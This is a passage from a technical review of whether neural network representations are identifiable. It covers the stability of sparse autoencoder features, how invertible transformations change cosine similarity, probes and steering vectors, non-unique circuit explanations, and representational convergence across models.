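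| Pythia-160M | + penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

In the second row, two runs learned nearly the same atoms, but their codes agreed on only about half of the active ones. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and applied a standard search algorithm to the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the one-step encoders rather than the dictionaries.

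On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients helped most. The full set of changes gave the lowest error but less overlap than the unmodified autoencoder, although the distance between codes was smaller. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the version with the penalty had the highest overlap, at 0.585. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably improve stability on real activations.

### Failed uniqueness or failed training?

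Two training runs can learn different dictionaries because several dictionaries are equally good, or because training doesn't reach the best one. Better training can solve only the second problem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss's many local optima, and their finding that longer training increases the overlap between runs supports this. But experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, clearly show both problems.

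Song and colleagues got different dictionaries from different runs when they trained autoencoders with 160 atoms on data with 80 features. The best-matching atoms had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several atoms can represent one feature equally well, so runs can differ in their surplus atoms even when they all recover the true features. With 80 atoms for 800 features, these similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because the dictionary was too small.

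*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure of uniqueness, in an artificial model where groups of features occupied a low-dimensional subspace. Different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different atoms, as happens with features that always occur together. In language models, the unstable features individually contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Two autoencoders can therefore represent most of an activation more similarly than a low percentage of shared features suggests.

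In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active at a time, ordinary autoencoders reached a similarity of 0.48 to the true features, with a reconstruction error of 0.026. Autoencoders trained to put their features in a fixed order reached 0.81, with an error of 0.007. Since a much better solution existed, the ordinary runs clearly failed in training and did not reach one of several equally good optima. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, however, the ordered autoencoders were less stable overall than the alternatives, though their highest-ranked features were more stable.

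Good reconstruction doesn't prove that training has succeeded either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, about eight of them active at once. In most settings, some features could occur only with a "parent" feature. None of the runs recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the best of the ten settings, an average of 3.6% of the true features had their own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, and a more standard optimiser setup reached the same plateau.

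The learned codes had on average between 75 and 123 active atoms, counting even tiny values. Any set of more than 64 atoms in 64 dimensions is linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply to these codes. The experiment used an older type of autoencoder, and Plascencia presents the result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what this training procedure finds.

A one-step encoder can fail to recover feature strengths even with the right dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. But the example also involves a failure of uniqueness, because the last two atoms point in opposite directions and no encoder could have recovered their strengths from the activation. The paper proves unique recovery only in the limit of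 extreme sparsity, where two features almost never occur together.

For real networks, the strongest evidence of reproducible features comes from varying dictionary size. Peng and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep them. They tested this on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal components shared at most 15%. These results are stronger evidence that the common features are statistically identifiable than that the embedding models are built from them, because all the dictionaries came from the same kind of autoencoder and could share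 its biases.

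## What can an interpreter trust when a representation is only partly determined?

An interpreter usually examines one trained model. If another model makes identical predictions but lacks some geometric property of the first, that property can't follow from the predictions, so it must come from the architecture, the training procedure or chance. How many properties the predictions do determine depends on which transformations of the representation the data do not rule out.

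### Readings that survive

Some theorems identify hidden factors only up to transformations that fit none of the four standard classes. The auxiliary-variable theorem allows a separate nonlinear transformation of each coordinate, and the theorems about content and style allow nonlinear transformations that mix the content coordinates. The table shows which observations hold in every equivalent model once we translate the coordinate, probe or direction into that model.

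| What may still change | Single coordinates | Angles and distances | Linear probes | Parallel differences and steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each coordinate bends separately | Yes, apart from spacing | No | Only on one coordinate | Only along one axis |
| Rotation or reflection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any invertible matrix | No | No | Yes | Yes |
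| Mixing and bending within a block | No, only whole blocks | No | No | No |
| Any invertible map | No | No | No | No |

The rows can't all be ranked from strict to loose, because bending preserves the axes but not the angles, and rotation does the reverse. After bending, for example, a coordinate that tracks an object's size still only rises or only falls as size increases, but equal steps in size no longer give equal steps in the coordinate. A rule such as "size above 3" still works with a new threshold, but a rule that adds size to brightness may not.

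Every row preserves which inputs have different representations. The last row preserves nothing else, and this is almost no information about a language model, because language models almost surely give every prompt its own final state.

Under linear identifiability, the final-layer representation of a language model is determined up to an invertible matrix. Such a matrix preserves what linear probes can recover and which differences between representations are parallel. The all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues extends this to some models that don't meet the diversity condition. Individual coordinates have no special status unless the architecture singles them out or a method such as independent component analysis finds preferred axes.

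Yao, Li and Liu (2026) checked other common measurements in the same way in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Multiplying a set of activations by any invertible matrix preserves the number of dimensions they span, but only rotation and uniform scaling preserve their principal components.

Stretching the activations also changes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. If we multiply the activations and the dictionary by a matrix A and adjust the encoder to match, every code stays the same, but A also multiplies the error vector. Stretching one axis tenfold makes squared errors along it count a hundred times as much. So two equivalent models can yield different dictionaries even if both autoencoders reach their optimum.

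### Cosine similarity

Suppose two texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.71. If we stretch the second axis tenfold and divide the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten, the embeddings become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.10. A token's unembedding changes from (2, 3) to (2, 0.3), but its scores after the two texts are still 2 and 5. The same holds for every other token, so the model's predictions don't change.

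Nearest neighbours can change too. Before the stretch, the first text is 1 away from the second text and 2 away from a third text at (3, 0). After the stretch, it is 10 away from the second and still 2 away from the third, so the third is now nearer. A suitable invertible matrix can give any two non-parallel embeddings any cosine similarity strictly between −1 and 1.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosine similarities between items in some recommender models depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. These models score an item for a user by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, we can rescale each axis of the item vectors and apply the inverse scaling to the user vectors without changing the scores or the penalty.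 In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scales gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero, while another gives graded similarities and the same recommendations. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three moderate choices of scale produced very different patterns of similarity.

As with word embeddings, penalising the two tables separately leaves only rotations undetermined, so the cosine similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open, however, whether these similarities match meaning best. One of their remedies is to compare users by predicted scores for all items, which don't depend on the scales. We can similarly compare two texts by their next-token probabilities, which are the same in every equivalent language model.

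Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from failing to normalise, and proves that axes can no longer be rescaled freely when embeddings must lie on the unit sphere. This helps if the training objective itself uses vectors of length 1. Normalising after ordinary dot-product training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by the vectors' lengths.

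The same problem arises inside attention heads. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, uses the cosine similarities between stored tokens' keys to select which tokens to discard. Changes to the queries and keys that cancel out in the attention scores can still alter these similarities, even with rotary position encoding. Yao, Li and Liu point out that KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They dispute that key geometry explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it is effective.

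Yao, Li and Liu accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but argue that any wider claim needs evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) offers related evidence from different models. In 13 of 17 language models, the directions of concepts in the final layer lay further towards the low-variance directions of the unembeddings than random directions did. An invertible matrix could erase this pattern by giving every direction the same variance without changing the predictions, so the predictions can't explain it. The cause is presumably something shared in how developers build and train these models.

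### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe computes a score w·h from an activation h. Researchers add a steering vector v to h to change the model's behaviour, and they often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Programs store w and v as lists of the same length, but the two transform differently. If every activation h becomes Ah, the steering vector becomes Av, because it is a difference of activations. The probe's weights, like unembeddings, must become A⁻ᵀw to keep the score the same.

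Suppose w and v are both (1, 1), and A again stretches the second axis tenfold.

| | Original model | Stretched model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Cosine similarity of w and v | 1 | 0.20 |
| Rise in the probe's score when we add v | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in the probe's score when we add w | 2 | 1.01 |

The steering vector has the same effect on the probe in both models, but the angle between the steering vector and the probe's weights differs, as does the effect of steering with those weights. Yao, Li and Liu prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors, other than always returning zero, works consistently under every invertible matrix. An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, provides a way to convert probes into steering vectors, but the researcher has to choose one. Yao, Li and Liu cite work that implicitly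 chooses the ordinary dot product by comparing probe weights with steering vectors using cosine similarity and adding both to activations.

The result of fitting a probe can also depend on the coordinates. Many researchers penalise large weights, and a probe needs smaller weights to read a feature along a stretched axis. The same penalty can therefore produce a more accurate probe in one model than in an equivalent one, even though equally good probes exist in both.

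Within one model, different steering vectors may have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) approximates the change in the output scores from adding a steering vector v as Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. Under this approximation, v and v + v₀ have the same effect if Jv₀ = 0. J differs between prompts, so for the effects to match on every prompt, v₀ must satisfy this equation for every J. At the last layer of a model that meets the diversity condition, only v₀ = 0 does, because a vector with no effect on any difference between scores would be orthogonal to the whole space.

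Their experiments steered the middle layers of a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the measured trait by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In another test, two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) produced similar scores. Many vectors may steer equally well, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment. The experiments therefore support the claim of exact equivalence less strongly than the practical warning that successful steering doesn't single out a direction.

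### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find a principled way to choose an inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. English–French and male–female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English–French and English–Russian are not. They define a causal inner product as one that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

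Each concept W has a direction u_W among the unembeddings, such as the typical difference between "queen" and "king", and the inner product has the form uᵀMu′ for some matrix M. If the inner product is causal, Mu_W has a dot product of zero with u_Z for every concept Z separable from W. Adding Mu_W to an embedding therefore changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but not those of "roi" against "king". So multiplying by M turns a direction for measuring a concept into a direction for steering it.

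To find M, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the space, this assumption determines M except for one positive number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

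⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹u′,

where C is the covariance of the unembeddings. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening.

The formula does solve the problem of equivalent models. If a matrix B multiplies every unembedding, the covariance becomes BCBᵀ, and

(Bu)ᵀ(BCBᵀ)⁻¹(Bu′) = uᵀC⁻¹u′.

Every equivalent model therefore gives the same angles. Many other choices, such as a covariance that weights words by their frequency, would also give angles that are the same across equivalent models, so invariance alone doesn't show that these angles reflect meaning.

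Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. For all but one concept, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than the differences between random pairs did. Most of the concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, though some related concepts, such as verb forms, were exceptions. Adding C⁻¹u_W for male–female to the embedding of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. This intervention isn't independent evidence for the geometry, because it measures the same quantity: at the last layer, the change in the log-odds of two words is by definition proportional to the inner product of u_W with the difference between the words' vectors.

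*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a more serious objection to this work and a sequel on hierarchies of concepts. It argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, and reports the same right angles for joy and sadness, for categories of randomly chosen objects, and for random, untrained unembeddings. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in the Gemma model it examines, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The results for the random categories and the untrained unembeddings show that near-orthogonality is weak evidence of learned structure. The result for joy and sadness is easier to defend, since a text can make both words more likely and the concepts may be separable.

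The method also can't handle every concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that, for example, no two single words differ only in truthfulness. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) adds that three independent concepts can't all be orthogonal in two dimensions. Under superposition, steering one feature must therefore affect others, whatever inner product is used.

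Evidence that the geometry is useful is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an autoencoder found no coherent features in an unembedding matrix that had not been whitened. *When Language Representations Interact* finds 28 contrasts between languages largely separable under the causal inner product, but the objection about random directions applies here too. Acharya and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another. As a control, they replaced C with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, true whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the random version did so in 51.0%, so the eigenvectors of the covariance made no detectable difference on this task.

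### Many explanations of one network

Even if we know every weight and activation in a single network, we might not find a unique explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for two kinds of explanation.

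One search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent descriptions, where a description treats each neuron as a logic gate. The same neuron can fit more than one description. For example, if its activation is the sum of the two input bits, it equals 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs, so it is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5.

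The other search began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could implement its steps. To test a match, researchers replace the neurons' activations with those from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

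Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit descriptions rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit description. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

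These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The task also has only four inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. More varied behaviour may therefore narrow the choice of explanations in larger models, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

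Stricter interventions can also rule out some explanations. For example, we could set the summing neuron's activation to values that never occur naturally, such as 0.7 or 1.3, and see where the next layer responds. If one unit there switches at 0.5 and another at 1.5, neither "OR" nor "AND" fully describes the neuron, and "counter" is a better description. Méloux and colleagues draw on the theory of causal abstraction to suggest a more general standard, that an explanation should account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Their own experiments swapped activations between inputs, which doesn't require an explanation to meet this standard.

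Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. A pragmatist would reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, after all, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to edit a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, but weaker if the goal is to know what the model will do on new inputs, where explanations that agree on all the tested cases can give different predictions.

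## Do the guarantees survive imperfect training and reach hidden layers?

Linear identifiability requires two models to have exactly equal output distributions, which real training runs don't produce. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that the embeddings of two models need not approach an exact linear relation as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models approaches zero.

### Close distributions with unrelated embeddings

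Suppose a classifier with four classes has two-dimensional embeddings and unembeddings. The four unembeddings have length ρ and point in the four compass directions. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its class. A second classifier is the same except that it swaps the unembeddings of "dog" and "car" and moves the embeddings of dog and car images to match.

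| Class | First model | Second model | First model's score for a cat image | Second model's score for a cat image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | East | East | ρ | ρ |
| Dog | North | West | 0 | −ρ |
| Car | West | North | −ρ | 0 |
| Plane | South | South | 0 | 0 |

No matrix turns the first model's embeddings into the second's. In the first model, a car's embedding is minus a cat's, and any matrix would preserve that relation, but in the second model the two are at a right angle. The divergence between the models is the same for every image:

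ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

The divergence is 0.13 when ρ = 3 and 0.0005 when ρ = 10. Longer unembeddings make both models almost certain of the right class, so their predictions converge even though the embeddings don't change. The exact theorem still holds because the divergence isn't zero at any finite length.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that such pairs exist in any space of two or more dimensions if there are more outputs than dimensions. In a simulation, they spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle and permuted them. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation (CCA) stayed at or below 0.001. If every input has a single correct label, the cross-entropy of both models also approaches zero, so a nearly perfect loss doesn't guarantee similar representations.

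### The information in unlikely outputs

When ρ = 10, the first model gives a cat image a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being a dog and 1 in 485 million of being a car. The second model swaps these two probabilities. The log-odds of "dog" against "car" are therefore 10 in one model and −10 in the other. This disagreement adds little to the divergence, which weights each output by its probability. But the likelihood-ratio proof uses unweighted log-odds, and needs M of them to recover an M-dimensional embedding.

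Nielsen and colleagues point out that language models are in a similar position, because only a few next tokens are plausible after most texts. Suppose 20 tokens share nearly all the probability. A small divergence then determines 19 log-odds accurately, but an embedding may have 768 coordinates. The rest of the embedding depends on the odds between tokens that the model almost never predicts in that context.

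They also trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different random starts. Images of each class formed a cluster, and some clusters, such as cats and dogs, were neighbours in every run. Other clusters had different neighbours in different runs. Trucks, for example, lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The networks from these two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

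This pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but the divergence between their distributions was about 1.13, so it doesn't show that the same can happen when the distributions are nearly equal. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, so the ten clusters almost had to crowd around a centre, each with few neighbours. Networks with hundreds of dimensions may not have this problem.

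### A distance that guarantees similarity

To obtain a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues needed a distance that counts unlikely outputs as much as likely ones. Their log-likelihood variance distance starts with one output and a pivot. For every input, we divide each model's log-probability for the output by the standard deviation of that model's log-odds between the output and the pivot. We then subtract one model's result from the other's and take the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. A constant difference adds nothing to the distance because it only shifts the embeddings.

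We repeat this for the pivot and the other outputs, then swap the roles of inputs and outputs to compare the unembeddings. The distance is the largest of these standard deviations, apart from two terms with very small weights that compare the scales themselves.

If this distance is at most ε, the theorem gives

dissimilarity of the representations ≤ 2Mε,

where the dissimilarity is 0 for representations that match up to a suitable linear map and 1 for unrelated ones. The bound follows because each of the M log-odds that determine an embedding combines two log-probabilities, and so has an error of at most 2ε.

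The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem guarantees only that their dissimilarity is below 6.2, which is true of any two networks. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of an artificial model, a distance of 0.25 corresponded to a dissimilarity below 0.1. The distance must also include all outputs but one, which in a language model means almost the whole vocabulary, including tokens whose odds the training text barely constrains.

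A further experiment tested whether larger networks are more similar to each other. The networks had layers of 16 to 256 units and classified points in the plane by angle into 4 to 18 classes. Among networks with over 90% accuracy, wider ones had smaller distances between their distributions, less variation in those distances and more similar representations. No theorem yet explains this trend.

In a 2026 follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues measured differences between logits instead. For a cat image in the four-class example, the log-odds of "dog" against "car" differ by 2ρ, so this distance grows as the divergence shrinks. They proved that when the logit distance is small, the models' embeddings have a high canonical correlation and the models approximately share linearly encoded concepts. Under strong assumptions, a small divergence also limits the logit distance, but this guarantee is typically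 too weak to be useful.

In the follow-up's distillation experiments, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher, students that matched the teacher's logits preserved its representation better than students that minimised the divergence. Matching logits is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to apply the teacher's probes to the student.

### Hidden layers and distorted distances

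These guarantees cover only the layer just before the output, but interpretability researchers often study earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem for hidden layers. It has an error term because the later layers may stretch or shrink distances. The term doesn't cover imperfect training, because the theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum.

Write f for the layers up to the hidden representation and g for the layers after it. Suppose that g multiplies every small distance by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. If L = 0, g preserves distances exactly. The theorem states that if all optimal models compute the same outputs, any two of their hidden representations agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) with an error of at most

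c_D √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the representation (the largest distance between any two of its points), and c_D is a constant that depends on the number of dimensions D.

The proof compares two models with equal outputs, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If g′ is invertible on these outputs, the map T = g′⁻¹∘g turns f(x) into f′(x). T applies the distortion of g and then undoes that of g′, so it changes small distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². The theorem also assumes that the hidden representations fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding up small steps along these lines extends the bound to large distances. A 2001 result from geometry then shows that a map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid motion.

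The constant c_D makes the numerical guarantee very weak. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so the error bound is smaller than the diameter only if L is below 0.0014, which means the later layers may change distances by no more than about 0.14%. The constant doesn't fall as dimensions are added. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why low distortion favours agreement than for certifying a particular network.

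The application to language models also has a gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the layer before the output as the shared output of the two models, but the data determine that layer only up to an invertible matrix. Suppose the later layers leave the hidden vectors unchanged in both models, so L = 0. One model's hidden vectors can still be stretched tenfold along an axis relative to the other's, if its unembeddings compensate, and then no rigid motion maps one model's hidden vectors onto the other's. Using the log-odds as the output closes this gap, since equivalent models share them. The output matrix then counts as one of the later layers, so it must not distort distances much either.

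### From rotations to individual axes

A second theorem of Nelson and colleagues concerns the remaining rotation. If two representations agree up to an invertible matrix and an error of ε, then whitening followed by independent component analysis (ICA) makes them agree up to a signed permutation, with an error of at most

Kε + K′ε².

Neither constant depends on ε, but both can be large. If the representation has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, whitening multiplies any error in that direction by 100. The constants also grow when the best rotation is only slightly better than nearby ones, because a small error can then turn the axes a long way. This happens when the components are nearly Gaussian. ICA must also converge to the best rotation, which must be unique apart from the order and signs of the components.

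### Tests on trained networks

The first experiment used autoencoders that compress images of handwritten digits to two numbers. Nelson and colleagues controlled distortion through the activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a leak α. With their choice of weights, the three-layer decoder can change distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and 1.4 for α = 0.9. When the measured distortion was lower, the codes from two autoencoders matched more closely after being aligned by a rigid motion, even if the digits were reconstructed imperfectly. Separate autoencoders for each digit showed the same pattern, so the result didn't depend on how the clusters of different digits were arranged.

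Next, they compared published models that developers had trained separately on the same data. The table shows the average distance between matched representations, as a fraction of the diameter, after fitting each kind of transformation. For the ICA column, they applied ICA to each model's representations and then matched the components. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. One of the two masked autoencoder pairs compares models of different sizes.

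| Models | Signed permutation | Rigid motion and scaling | Any matrix | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA, which finds its axes without using the other model, achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best rigid motion offers over a signed permutation. Nelson and colleagues regard the table as support for both kinds of theorem. The support is weaker for rigid motions, because an arbitrary matrix removed a further half to two-thirds of the error between the masked autoencoders. Much of the difference between them was therefore stretching, which the hidden-layer theorem allows only when the decoder distorts distances. The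 Pythia and ResNet-18 comparisons don't test that theorem, because they used the layer just before the output.

Modularity measures how close each coordinate comes to tracking a single factor. On artificial images with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of three specialised methods in the main comparison scored 0.59. But another method, which restricts the representation to discrete values, averaged 0.76 in Nelson and colleagues' appendix.

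Their test on cell images used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscopy. Classifiers had to detect whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene, and were tested on images from laboratory plates not used in their training. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random disrupted sample above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six genes, it was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. A random rotation after whitening gave only 0.70. Rotation doesn't remove information, but these classifiers split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit from well-chosen axes. The result shows that the ICA axes are useful in one model, but it doesn't show whether another training run would find the same ones.

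### Does the condition hold in language models?

Weight decay, residual connections and similar techniques tend to reduce distortion, but probably not enough for a useful bound. Nelson and colleagues show that if a network's derivative matrix stretches every direction by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the distortion factor is at most 1.22. Even then, the error bound in three dimensions is 13 diameters. Small distortions also accumulate with depth. Twelve layers that can each stretch distances by 5% can together stretch them by 80%.

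Good prediction can also require distortion. Suppose two photographs of different cats have the same correct class probabilities. Under the diversity condition, an optimal classifier must give both photographs the same final embedding. If an earlier layer represents them differently, the later layers must shrink the distance between those representations to zero, which no finite L allows. The same conflict arises in language models whenever a detail of the text no longer affects the predictions.

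Transformers raise two more difficulties. Through attention, later layers compute a prediction from the hidden vectors of earlier tokens as well as the last one, so the theorem must be applied to all the tokens' vectors as a single representation, which has far more dimensions. Text is also discrete, so the possible representations are isolated points and can't fill a convex region. Without convexity, a map can preserve all distances within each cluster of points and still rearrange the clusters, much as the CIFAR-10 networks did.

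For these reasons, the theorem doesn't apply to current language models as it stands. A version for text would have to limit the distortion of large distances directly, and researchers could estimate that distortion by comparing distances between the same pairs of prompts in different layers.

Some internal properties of language models can be compared without matching hidden vectors. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures each input token's influence by the derivatives of the logits with respect to that token's input embedding. It proves that two models with nearly equal logits have nearly equal influences under three assumptions: the next token depends sufficiently on the one before it, influence fades with distance, and the derivatives change smoothly. Without the smoothness assumption, two models could have nearly equal logits but very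 different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10.

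## Do these theorems explain why different networks learn similar representations?

Separately trained networks often represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when their architectures and training objectives differ. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list shared representations among the regularities that call for an explanation. Identifiability theory suggests this one:

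1. A training objective has an essentially unique optimum, so all optimal models have the same representation up to some simple transformation.
2. Good models come close to the optimum.
3. Good models therefore have similar representations.

Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to models with different objectives. Ordinary classification, InfoNCE and DIET all minimise a cross-entropy, and each has a theorem about recovering hidden factors. In their view, this helps explain why so many objectives produce similar representations.

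The likelihood-ratio proof compares two models with the same output distribution, so it doesn't apply to a classifier and a contrastive encoder, which have different kinds of output. We can link their representations only if both models recover the same true factors, so we need structural identifiability and its assumptions about the data. Even under those assumptions, the two models may recover different factors. A contrastive encoder provably recovers only the factors that its augmentations leave unchanged, and Reizinger and colleagues conclude that different augmentations may lead to different shared representations.

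### The conditions and the evidence

The best-known evidence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs and found that models that solved more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

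Their score was neighbour overlap. For each input, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counted how many appeared in both lists. The score is the average count divided by k. With k = 10, the highest overlap between a vision and a language model was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the 10 neighbours matched. Random lists would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

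These comparisons meet few of the conditions in the theorems.

| Condition for linear identifiability | Vision and language models in the 2024 study |
|---|---|
| Same data distribution | Images for one model, text for the other |
| Equal predictions | Different kinds of output |
| Comparison just before the output | Best match over all pairs of layers |
| Equal widths, or a correction for unused directions | Various widths, no correction |
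| A score that ignores any invertible matrix | A score that ignores only rigid motions and uniform scaling |

Unequal widths are the least serious problem, because Marconato and colleagues' theorem allows them. Nearly equal predictions would not be enough to guarantee similar representations, since the models in Nielsen and colleagues' four-class example make almost the same predictions but have unrelated embeddings. The hidden-layer theorem could extend the guarantee to earlier layers, but only if later layers barely distort distances.

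The mismatch in the last row means that equivalent models can have different nearest neighbours, so a low overlap doesn't contradict linear identifiability. A high overlap shows more agreement than the theorem guarantees, so something else has to explain the extra agreement.

The argument works best when models share the same data and objective and we compare their last layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The contrastive models that Roeder and colleagues tested in 2020 are close to this case. The theorems about equal predictions do not explain why a vision model and a language model would learn similar representations.

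### Training after the text

Reinforcement learning weakens the first step of the argument. During pretraining, the only optimal output distribution for a language model is the distribution of the text. Developers then train the model to earn rewards for, say, correct answers. If several answers earn the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal, so two equally successful models can have different output distributions.

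A common remedy is a penalty, with strength β, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pretrained model. The optimum is then unique:

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where p₀ is the pretrained model's distribution and r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had after pretraining. But this optimum depends on p₀, r and β, and different developers have no reason to choose the same ones. The likelihood-ratio proof still applies to any two models with equal predictions. There is just less reason to expect equal predictions.

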